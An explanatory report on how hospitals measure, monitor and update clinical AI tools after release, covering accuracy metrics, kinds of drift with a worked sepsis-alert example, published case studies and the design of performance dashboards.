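# Monitoring and Updating Clinical AI Tools After Release

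## Clinical AI tools and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a trained model to predict, detect, recommend or write something for patient care. Hospitals use these tools to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), read scans, flag patients at risk of suicide and draft visit notes. The model is trained on past records, but patients, equipment and clinical habits keep changing after training ends, so a tool that passed its tests at release may be less accurate two years later. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a tool's accuracy while clinicians are using it. Updating means changing the tool after release to restore or improve that accuracy.

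Researchers define clinical AI tools by whether their output can affect a patient's care. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) covers algorithms for diagnosis, treatment, prognosis or triage, but not those that predict waiting times or plan staffing. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) also includes text-generating tools, and excludes administrative software unless it affects care or safety. The number of these tools is growing fast. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, listed 692 AI-enabled devices when Andersen and colleagues wrote. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total at about 1,600 in September 2026.

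### Three kinds of tool

A risk score turns a patient's record into a probability. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes two that Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs. LACE+, which comes from hospitals in Ontario, estimates at discharge the chance that a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. VSAIL, which Vanderbilt built, estimates on arrival the chance that a patient will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide in the next 30 days. For LACE+, the hospital can get most labels (the true answers used to check predictions) by waiting a month, although a patient who goes to a different hospital will look like one who stayed well.

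An image reader takes a scan and reports a finding, such as bleeding inside the skull. Radiology leads the FDA's list of AI devices, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covers a July 2026 study that found the growth in approvals concentrated in image-rich specialties. To measure an image reader's accuracy, someone, typically a radiologist, has to read the same scan and supply a label to compare with the tool's finding.

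A note writer, or ambient scribe, drafts the clinical note from the conversation between clinician and patient. Because there is no single correct note, evaluators measure other things. The hospital study in Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), for example, assessed documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarised a comparison of two scribes with usual documentation in outpatient visits. Some measures of burnout improved, but both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies, which measuring documentation time alone would not have revealed. The accuracy measures defined below apply directly to risk scores and image readers, but to use them on a note writer, evaluators must first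 break its notes into statements that a reviewer can mark right or wrong, such as that the patient takes a listed drug.

### Who can change a tool

The maker (a company, a research group or the hospital's own data scientists) trains the model and issues any new version. The hospital connects it to its records and decides which patients it covers. Davis and colleagues argue that the hospital also has both a right and a duty to check how the model performs locally. Clinicians act on the output or ignore it, and they sometimes notice that a tool is failing before any statistic changes. The regulator decides which tools may be sold and which later changes need a new review.

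Some algorithms keep learning as data arrive, but Davis and colleagues observed that health care relied mostly on static models, which do not change until a person adjusts or replaces them. If a static model's accuracy changes by more than chance would explain and nobody has modified it, the cause is a change in the patients, the data feed or how staff use the tool. All of these changes are called drift.

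Ownership determines who may update a model. Vanderbilt has full control of VSAIL and planned to retrain it on newer data. When a hospital licenses a proprietary model, the contract may forbid recalibration (adjusting the output risks) or retraining (fitting the model again), or the maker's documentation may be too limited for either. The hospital can still switch the tool off. Some makers update their models on a schedule. The American College of Surgeons, for example, updates its surgical risk models twice a year.

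The FDA refused in April 2026 to accept makers' own post-market monitoring plans in place of pre-market notification for radiology AI devices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency cited variable device performance and the limits of such monitoring. It has not settled the rules for generative devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper outlined several possible approaches to post-market monitoring and invited comments until 19 October.

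Clearance is weak evidence that a device benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only 3 to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. Lunde searched ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, so the true figures may be somewhat higher, but it would take a great many overlooked trials to change the conclusion.

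### One month of an invented sepsis alert

Later sections also use the following invented example. A hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, and an AI tool predicts each patient's risk of sepsis. The tool raises an alert when the predicted risk reaches 10%. In an ordinary month, 50 of the patients have sepsis, and the tool raises 100 alerts, of which 35 are correct.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
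|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| No alert | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 35 of 100, or 35%. The inverse of PPV is the number needed to screen, about 2.9 in this case, so staff answer roughly three alerts for each real case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV the more clinically relevant of the two, because a clinician starts from the alert and does not yet know the outcome. But PPV, unlike sensitivity, does not account for the 15 septic patients who got no alert.

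PPV also depends on how common the condition is among the patients a tool covers. During VSAIL's first year in use at Vanderbilt, the median monthly number needed to screen was 19. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the median rose to 136, so PPV fell from about 5% to under 1%. Davis and colleagues found that the median was 22 among patients like those the model was first meant for, so its accuracy for them had barely changed.

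Plain accuracy, the share of all patients a tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. The invented alert classifies 920 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly, because only 50 have the condition.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For sepsis, AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without in which the septic patient has the higher score. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 50 × 950, or 47,500, such pairs, but the AUROC cannot be calculated from the table because it records only whether each patient's score fell above or below the 10% threshold. The 35 × 885 pairs in which only the septic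 patient had an alert must be in the right order, and the 15 × 65 pairs in which only the non-septic patient had one must be in the wrong order. The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so models with AUROCs anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98 could have produced the same month of alerts.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Dividing every risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold, so the alerts would stop. This error would destroy calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The simplest measure of calibration is the O:E ratio, the number of observed outcomes divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted risks. In the example, the 1,000 risks add up to 50 and 50 patients have sepsis, so the ratio is 1. If 60 patients had sepsis with the same predictions, the ratio would be 1.2, a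 sign that the predicted risks are too low on average.

A ratio of 1 does not show that a model's predictions are right for individual patients. If 5% of patients had the outcome, a model that gave everyone a 5% risk would score 1 but could not tell patients apart. Risks that are too high for some patients and too low for others can also cancel out in the total. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot, which compares observed frequency with predicted risk across the whole range, as the main tool. They also use the calibration slope to summarize one common fault. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks predicted too high and low risks too low.

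A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues used data from 894 women to examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, which is high, but its O:E ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

None of this settles whether an alert is worth having. That depends on how much harm a false alert does relative to the good of a true one, and net benefit builds the judgement into the arithmetic:

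net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × pt/(1 − pt)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and pt is the threshold probability. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* defines pt as the risk at which a decision maker would be indifferent between intervening and not. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which means accepting up to nine false alerts for each true one. The sepsis alert then has a net benefit of 35/1,000 − 65/1,000 × 1/9, or about 0.028. This is equivalent to catching 28 cases per 1,000 admissions with no false alerts. Treating every patient as septic would give 50/1,000 − 950/1,000 × 1/9, or about −0.056, and treating nobody would give zero. The alert has a higher net benefit than either alternative, which is Van Calster and colleagues' test of usefulness.

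The threshold is a medical choice, and doctors disagree about it. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 false positives for each true one, to 40%, which accepts up to three for every two. In the sepsis example, where 35 of the 100 alerts are true and 65 are false, net benefit falls to zero if staff judge the harm of a false alert to be 35/65, or a little over half, of the benefit of a true one.

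El Arab and colleagues cite an independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely installed commercial tool, which found poor discrimination and calibration, low sensitivity and a potentially heavy load of alerts. Monitoring can miss such problems if it leaves out the relevant measures. Of the 39 sources on monitoring in the review by Andersen and colleagues, 27 described accuracy measures such as sensitivity and PPV, 11 described discrimination and only 6 described calibration. Few gave any reason for their choice of measures.

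### The questions Davis, Walsh and Matheny set out

A hospital that can compute all of these numbers still has to decide who computes them, how often, and what to do when one changes. In 2022, Davis and colleagues listed ten such questions that had no best practice, grouped under maintenance policies, performance monitoring and model updating.

One policy question is how much control a hospital should have over the upkeep of a model it doesn't own. Another is how the hospital can keep performance comparable across demographic groups, since accuracy may decay faster for some than for others, and when a widening gap justifies pausing the tool. A third is how the hospital should tell clinicians that a model has changed. The surgeons' risk calculator displays a banner after an update, but Davis and colleagues doubted that a banner would be enough for a model that returns to service after a pause.

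Davis and colleagues asked at what level (one hospital, a region, a country) to monitor and maintain a model, which aspects of performance to track, how large a change has to be before it matters, and whether to also track things like the model's inputs or new clinical guidelines. Vanderbilt, for example, uses LACE+ to benchmark its quality of care, and its ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have been falling in the last year of the study. That could mean the hospital was preventing readmissions or the model was losing calibration. Recalibrating to local data would correct a loss of calibration, but it would also hide any real improvement in care. Davis and colleagues concluded that benchmarks need maintenance at the widest relevant level, while tools that guide decisions about individual patients need it locally. Local maintenance is hard for small hospitals, which may have too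 few cases to distinguish drift from noise.

The questions about updating are which method to choose, from recalibration to full revision of the model, whether to base the decision on statistical or clinical significance, and how to handle outcomes that the tool itself has altered. For example, if a sepsis alert prompts early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Retraining on enough such cases would remove a useful warning.

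### How little direct evidence there is

In 2026, El Arab and colleagues examined 25 earlier reviews and found that nearly all recommended monitoring, but there was little agreement on methods, thresholds for action or what to do once a threshold is crossed. Because the reviews cite some of the same sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent opinions would be.

The same group then reviewed the primary studies in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), published in July. They searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 and retrieved 1,214 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 628, read 153 in full and kept 18. Of the 135 papers they excluded after full reading, 36 had no original data and 34 stopped at model development or internal validation. The 18 remaining studies varied, so El Arab and colleagues sorted them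 into five classes and set out what each type of study can and cannot establish.

| Class of evidence | What the studies do | What they can support | What they cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Follow a tool after it enters routine care | That monitoring can pick up problems in practice | That one monitoring system improves outcomes more than another |
| Near-live | Run a tool on current patients without guiding care (shadow mode) | How the tool behaves locally in real time | How clinicians and the tool interact in routine care |
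| Monitoring methods | Test drift detection, recalibration or retraining, sometimes by simulation | Why monitoring may fail and how to design it | That the methods work in live care |
| Robustness and pre-deployment safety | Test a tool at other sites or times, or audit its errors | Whether performance varies by place or period | Safe routine use after release |
| Governance and implementation | Study oversight, staffing, training and usability | Which conditions help or hinder monitoring | Safety of the model itself |

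Only a few of the 18 studies belong in the top row, and those are mostly from high-income countries and lean towards radiology. They do show that monitoring can reveal specific patterns in a tool's errors. One study of a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull linked its false positives to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artifacts. None of the 18 was an interventional trial, so the review has no experimental evidence on whether monitoring benefits patients. Two studies of language models in radiology fell into the pre-deployment class, so neither is evidence about monitoring a text-generating tool in live use.

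El Arab and colleagues included only papers in English and did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or vendors' documents, so their review would miss a hospital that has run a good dashboard for years without publishing on it. Two years earlier, Andersen and colleagues had searched more broadly, including grey literature and all languages, and required only that a source specify its metrics or statistics. They included 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Nine sources reported a method that had been tested or used in a clinic.

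## Drift: why accuracy changes after release

Drift has four main causes. In covariate shift, the hospital treats a different mix of patients. In prevalence shift, the outcome becomes rarer or more common. In concept drift, the same symptoms and test results now indicate a different risk. The data can also change while the patients stay the same, because the hospital adopts a new coding system, laboratory test or scanner, or because a data feed breaks.

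*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives formal definitions, using X for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. Covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of inputs, but not P(Y|X), the risk for a patient with given inputs. Prevalence shift changes P(Y), the outcome rate, but not P(X|Y), the inputs typical of patients with and without the outcome. Concept drift changes P(Y|X).

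The UK medicines regulator hosted an expert group on drift, whose conclusions appear in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026). The group counts a new scanner or measuring method as covariate shift, since it too alters the inputs. It is still useful in practice to separate changes in the data supply from changes in the patients, because a hospital can sometimes repair a data feed and leave the model alone, but it can't reverse a change in its patients.

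### A different mix of patients

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model across four health systems. From three weeks before the first local COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The loss of healthier patients explains only part of that rise, since 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14%. The rest came from more patients crossing the alert threshold.

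Wong and colleagues found evidence of a heavier workload, but they did not measure accuracy, so their study does not show that the model got worse. The extra alerts may have been correct. Nurses still had to answer them, and at the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts and the hospital paused the tool.

Covariate shift usually changes the number of alerts and the PPV, as it did when Vanderbilt extended its suicide-risk model to a broader population. Its effect on calibration depends on the model. If the predicted risks are right for every kind of patient, they stay right when the patient mix changes. But most models are less reliable for patients who were rare in the training data, and those patients can become common when the mix changes. AUROC can also fall even if every predicted risk is still correct. For example, when the healthiest patients leave a ward, those who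 remain are more alike and so harder to rank.

### A rarer or more common outcome

Suppose sepsis becomes half as common in the invented hospital, with 25 cases a month among 1,000 patients, and patients with and without sepsis otherwise look the same as before. The tool still flags 70% of the septic patients, an average of 17.5 a month. It also still flags 65/950, or 6.8%, of the other 975 patients, an average of 66.7 a month. PPV is therefore 17.5/(17.5 + 66.7), or about 21%.

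| | 50 cases a month | 25 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 84 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| PPV | 35% | 21% |
| Number needed to screen | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Patients classified correctly | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.028 | 0.010 |

AUROC does not change, because the scores among septic patients and among non-septic patients are the same as before. Plain accuracy rises slightly. But staff now answer almost five alerts for each real case, up from three, and the tool loses nearly two thirds of its net benefit.

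The O:E ratio falls as well. Suppose that septic patients average a predicted risk of 24% and the others 4%. In an ordinary month, the predictions add up to 50 × 0.24 + 950 × 0.04, or 50 cases, which matches the number observed. In a month with 25 septic patients, they add up to 45, so the ratio is 25/45, or 0.56.

The model now overestimates each patient's risk by a predictable amount. Bayes' theorem implies that every patient's odds of sepsis shrink by the same factor, (25/975)/(50/950), or about 0.49, so a patient whose inputs used to mean a 10% risk now has a risk of about 5%. Prevalence shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, and the distinction between it and concept drift is partly a matter of definition. Prevalence shift is easier to correct because one adjustment to the model's intercept, the constant in its formula, corrects every patient's predicted risk.

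The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) saw something close to the invented case. Its Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than 5 million veterans by their chance of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and several VA offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans for 2016 to 2020. The outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0% and PPV from 18.3% to 14.3%, while AUROC was stable. The score classified 89.9% of veterans correctly in both the first year and the last.

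The outcome rate fell by 21% and PPV by 22% in relative terms, so the rarer outcome accounts for nearly all of the lost PPV. Kolla and colleagues also found large shifts in 19 of the model's inputs, many of them related to clinic visits, telehealth and hospital stays. Retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift, which also fits the rarer outcome as the explanation. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so the O:E ratio was about 1.0 at the start and 0.8 at the end. The miscalibration was in the highest-risk groups, where the score matters most.

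The decline also made a quality measure that depends on the score less reliable. This measure is the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, and it barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among those who had a visit, the proportion who were neither hospitalised nor dead within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of this rise may not reflect a true fall in illness, because some veterans probably stayed at home during the pandemic with problems that would once have put them in hospital. If so, the label, hospitalisation or death, no longer indicated the same level of illness.

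### A changed link between inputs and outcome

Concept drift can begin when the definition of a disease changes. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a revised threshold for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, after which a patient with the same result may gain or lose the diagnosis. They also note that hospitals define sepsis differently, and that models trained under one definition have performed poorly under another. Pathology tools face this problem continually because the criteria for grading and staging tumours keep evolving, as Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI*.

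Concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), can also begin with a change in medicine. Early models for diagnosing COVID-19 had no input for vaccination, so once vaccines arrived, patients with identical inputs could have quite different risks. Rotalinti and colleagues classify this case as covariate shift caused by a hidden variable, but P(Y|X) still changed for those models.

Concept drift can change any of the measures, depending on which patients it affects. If a new treatment halved every patient's risk, the ranking of patients would stay the same and AUROC would barely change, but the O:E ratio would fall to 0.5. If the treatment worked only for the patients with the highest scores, some of them would be at lower risk than patients ranked below them, and both AUROC and the O:E ratio would fall.

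A model can lose calibration while keeping its discrimination, as Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They used 2003 admissions to VA hospitals across the country to build seven models that predict hospital-acquired acute kidney injury, then tested each model on the following nine years of admissions. All seven kept their discrimination but overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the machine learning models. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed it, because AUROC measures discrimination and not calibration.

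The 2017 study also connected these patterns to their causes. Overprediction grew as the rate of kidney injury changed, as in the sepsis example. The models diverged when the associations between predictors and outcome changed. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt thesis, extends the comparison to models of death within 30 days of admission. Random forests and neural networks again drifted less than most regressions, but a penalised logistic regression, which shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting, did about as well as the random forest, so the advantage is not limited to machine learning. All of these were research models that no clinician was using.

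### A changed data supply

A routine software update to mammography equipment tripled the number of women whom one AI system would have recalled for further tests. The update had altered the images, so the system needed new decision thresholds even though the AI model and the population had not changed. Rotalinti and colleagues describe this retrospective evaluation and a much slower example, in which the bulbs in the light boxes used for eye tests dim over the years and measured eyesight gradually worsens. Such changes can shift sensitivity, the false positive rate and calibration in either direction. They may affect only one site or machine, so a hospital-wide average can hide them.

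Missing data can also make a tool less accurate. Conversation Connect, a tool at a large academic cancer centre, predicts before each visit whether an outpatient will die within 180 days, using 159 variables from the previous six months of records. If the risk is 10% or more, it prompts the clinician to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed 237,336 visits from before and during the pandemic. Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall mortality were similar throughout. Yet the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the tool failed to flag, rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% in the second half of 2020.

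The likely reason is that patients were having fewer blood tests. The share of visits with no preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and in the later period the average predicted risk at these visits was 1.5%, compared with 14.0% at the others. Before the pandemic, a cancer patient with no recent tests was probably doing fairly well. During the pandemic, such a patient might have been avoiding the clinic, but the model still treated missing results as a sign of low risk. The drop in testing had caused concept drift, because a missing result no longer meant what it had meant in the training data.

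The later journal article, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), confirms a substantial and sustained drop in the identification of high-risk patients, although calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Tracking both of those measures would have given a hospital little warning. A count of flagged patients would have shown the change, because high-risk visits fell from 34.7% to 28.2% of the total.

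Newer evidence from tools in routine use also points to the data supply as a cause. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four tools at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives each measure at validation, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

| Tool | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
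| Inpatient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slopes of the deterioration and sepsis tools fell well below 1 within six months, while their AUROC hardly changed. The imaging tool lost the most discrimination of the four and the least calibration. Across all four tools, the slope fell more where more inputs were missing, but changes in patient demographics had little or no association with the fall. For the deterioration tool, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for demographics.

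These associations are suggestive, but each tool contributed at most two years of monthly data, and missing inputs and miscalibration were both rising over that period. Another change in how the wards worked could have caused either rise. Kopanitsa is also the sole author and did not name the tools, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

Tools built on a language model hosted by another company have a further weakness, because the company can change the model even when the hospital's data stay the same. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, an early model from OpenAI, repeated a radiology training exam after several months and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. These changes aren't drift in any of the senses above, and part of them may be the ordinary randomness of such models, but a clinician would have trouble telling them from drift.

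### Tools that stayed stable

A model can stay accurate despite large changes in patients and practice. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (2023), Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues studied a model at Amsterdam UMC that predicts whether a blood culture from an emergency patient will grow bacteria. They ran it in shadow mode for a year from October 2021, covering 3,035 visits. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data, and the share of patients admitted to hospital fell by more than chance would explain. Cultures were positive in 13.4% of visits, up from 11.5% in training. The average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier validations, and no month fell outside the limits the team had calculated for ordinary variation.

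The test was not very sensitive, however. Each month had about 250 visits, roughly 34 of them with a positive culture, and monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. A moderate decline could have gone unnoticed amid that variation. Schinkel and colleagues relied on the Brier score to assess calibration. It is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a positive culture, 0 for a negative one), so lower is better. The model scored 0.10, but a model that gave every patient a 13.4% risk would score 0.134 × 0.866, or about 0.12. A score of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence that the individual risks were right.

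Other evidence of stability is similarly mixed. The VA's score showed no significant drift on any measure between 2016 and 2018, and chance is a poor explanation for that result because the data covered millions of patients a year. At Vanderbilt, Davis and colleagues found no significant trend in the readmission model's O:E ratio over the first two and a half years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers kidney injury, sepsis and delirium models at several hospitals. AUROC was stable for all three conditions. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to affect the models' net benefit. Drift, and even a measurable loss of calibration, may therefore make no difference to a decision.

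*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, published in October 2026, reports a lung cancer model that uses only information available at diagnosis. On later patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.84 and stayed calibrated without adjustment, despite pandemic delays to treatment. However, it is a research model based on registry data, so it has not been tested on a live hospital feed.

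### How far decline can be predicted

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard types of model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. According to Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, the study used 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of cases. This widely quoted figure is a share of model and dataset pairs, mostly from outside medicine, so it cannot serve as a failure rate for clinical tools. Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* adds that the study kept only pairs with good initial performance, and pairs selected this way will tend to look somewhat worse later by chance alone. The study's other finding does apply to clinical tools: the accuracy of different models can change differently over time on the same data, as it did for the kidney injury models.

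The clinical studies also disagree on how long a model lasts. Guan and colleagues describe a Maryland study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in which models of in-hospital death remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. Two of Kopanitsa's tools were miscalibrated within six months. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes sepsis models rebuilt from public hospital data to imitate commercial products. Only some of them declined, but one fell over a decade from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525, little better than random. Several of the best-documented cases also span the start of the pandemic, so they probably overstate how often a tool suffers a sudden shock. None of these studies followed a representative sample of the tools that hospitals use, so they cannot establish a typical lifespan.

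A hospital can anticipate some declines because it usually knows in advance that it will replace a scanner, adopt a new coding system or extend a tool to more wards, and it can test the tool at that point. If the outcome rate changes and little else does, the arithmetic above gives the new PPV fairly closely. The hospital gets no such notice of a new disease or a gradual change in how often doctors order a test. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that covariate shift, prevalence shift and concept drift can all produce the same fall in performance, so the measures alone do not show the cause. The kidney injury models declined sometimes slowly and sometimes rapidly, and Davis and colleagues concluded in 2017 that updates should respond to the periods of rapid drift rather than only follow a fixed yearly or twice-yearly schedule.

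## What a performance dashboard should show

A performance dashboard is a screen that plots measurements of a clinical AI tool over time. It needs several measurements because a tool can fail in unrelated ways. A data feed can break, predictions can become inaccurate, or staff can stop reading alerts that are still correct. Published hospital designs group the measurements differently, but together they cover the five layers in the table.

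| Layer | What the dashboard shows | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Run counts, failed runs, processing time | Outages, scans that never reach the tool | Wrong output from a tool that runs normally |
| Inputs and outputs | Missing values, new scanner models, share of patients flagged | Broken feeds, a new patient mix | A changed link between inputs and outcome |
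| Accuracy | PPV, sensitivity, calibration | Wrong predictions, whatever the cause | Alerts that nobody acts on, recent errors that still lack labels |
| Clinician use | Alerts opened, followed and overridden | Ignored alerts, use on the wrong patients | Whether following an alert helped |
| Effects on care | Time to treatment, readmissions, deaths, staff time | An accurate tool that brings no benefit | The reason outcomes changed |

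Stanford Health Care groups its measurements into system integrity, performance and impact (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, 2025). System integrity includes the side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT, and impact is whether the tool continues to benefit clinicians and patients. Each tool's monitoring plan also states when the next review is due, who must act if a metric changes, and what they must do. Without these details, a dashboard may have no effect. *From glitter to gold* (2025), a paper on dashboards in many fields, notes that a dashboard has little value if nobody uses it and that few studies measure use.

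Vanderbilt designed its platform, VAMOS, around the people who would read it. For *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025), Salwei, Davis and colleagues held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, built a working version and then interviewed eight people about it. The design has summaries that expand when clicked and a separate page for each model. In Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, Peter Embi, who leads the work, says that the hospital can set bounds for each metric, and that a breach might lead staff to investigate, correct the model, notify clinical teams or pause the tool. Salwei and colleagues established what staff wanted from a dashboard but did not test whether it finds declines in model performance sooner or benefits patients.

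### Whether the tool runs and what data it receives

The most detailed published account of the lower layers comes from radiology at Mayo Clinic. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 tools that the clinic built itself, most of which outline organs or process images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails IT staff about technical failures every day, the team checks run counts and data drift every week, and each tool has a full review every year.

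The weekly counts dropped to zero for two tools that had failed silently. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped running because someone had changed the description attached to the MRI series and the routing software no longer recognised the series. The other, which outlines the prostate, stopped after a change in technical architecture. The team repaired the routing for the brain tool and retired the prostate tool, since another model already did the same job. Before this monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing, which delayed their reports.

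These two tools averaged 29 and 32 runs a week, so a week with no runs is very unlikely to be chance. For a rarely used tool, a week with no runs is weaker evidence of a fault. Two other Mayo tools average four runs a week, and if scans arrive independently of one another, each will have about one week a year with no runs even when it is working properly.

A dashboard should break down failed runs by scanner and image size, because a total can hide the cause. At Mayo, the monthly failure rate of a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck rose through much of 2024, while its running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported failures one at a time, and no one saw a pattern until the annual review put the cases together. Most involved images with large dimensions or very thin slices from new photon-counting CT scanners. The tool ran for over an hour on some of these images before failing.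 The team stopped sending it images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model. If the dashboard had broken down failures this way, the team might have found the cause months earlier.

A dashboard can show inputs and outputs without waiting for labels. Mayo's system raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or when a continuous value, such as slice thickness, falls outside its previous range. For a risk score, the equivalent measures are the share of missing laboratory results, the average predicted risk and the share of patients flagged. Tracking the share of patients flagged would have revealed the cancer centre's problem during the pandemic.

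Input checks also produce false alarms, because the patient population can change without making the tool less accurate. They miss concept drift altogether, because the relationship between inputs and outcome can change while the inputs look the same. Davis and colleagues therefore suggested in 2022 that hospitals also monitor changes in clinical guidelines, data standards and software. Marking the dates of these changes on every chart takes little work and makes a sudden jump easier to explain. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) adds the tool's version and configuration to the list.

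### Which measure of accuracy, for which use

*AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital. Its AUROC passed the usual standard, meaning that it ranked patients reasonably well overall. But an oversight committee then asked how often the model's high-risk flags were correct, and learned that more than half of the flags staff received were false alarms.

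The measure at the top of the page should match the decision the tool supports. For an alert, it should be PPV or the number needed to screen, with sensitivity beside it so that a tool can't look better just by flagging fewer people. If clinicians discuss the predicted risk with patients, calibration matters most, particularly near the risks at which they would change treatment. Mayo judges some of its organ-outlining tools by the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the tool's outline and a specialist's corrected version (1 is a perfect match). When several clinics use one model for different purposes, Davis and colleagues recommend tracking a range of measures.

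For its suicide-risk model, VSAIL, Vanderbilt chose to report the number needed to screen, which is how many patients staff must screen to find one true case. A clinic deciding whether to adopt the tool has to weigh that work against the cases found. When the hospital extended the model to many more patients, the monthly median rose from 19 to 136. At ten minutes per screening, the staff time needed to find one true case would have risen from about three hours to nearly 23.

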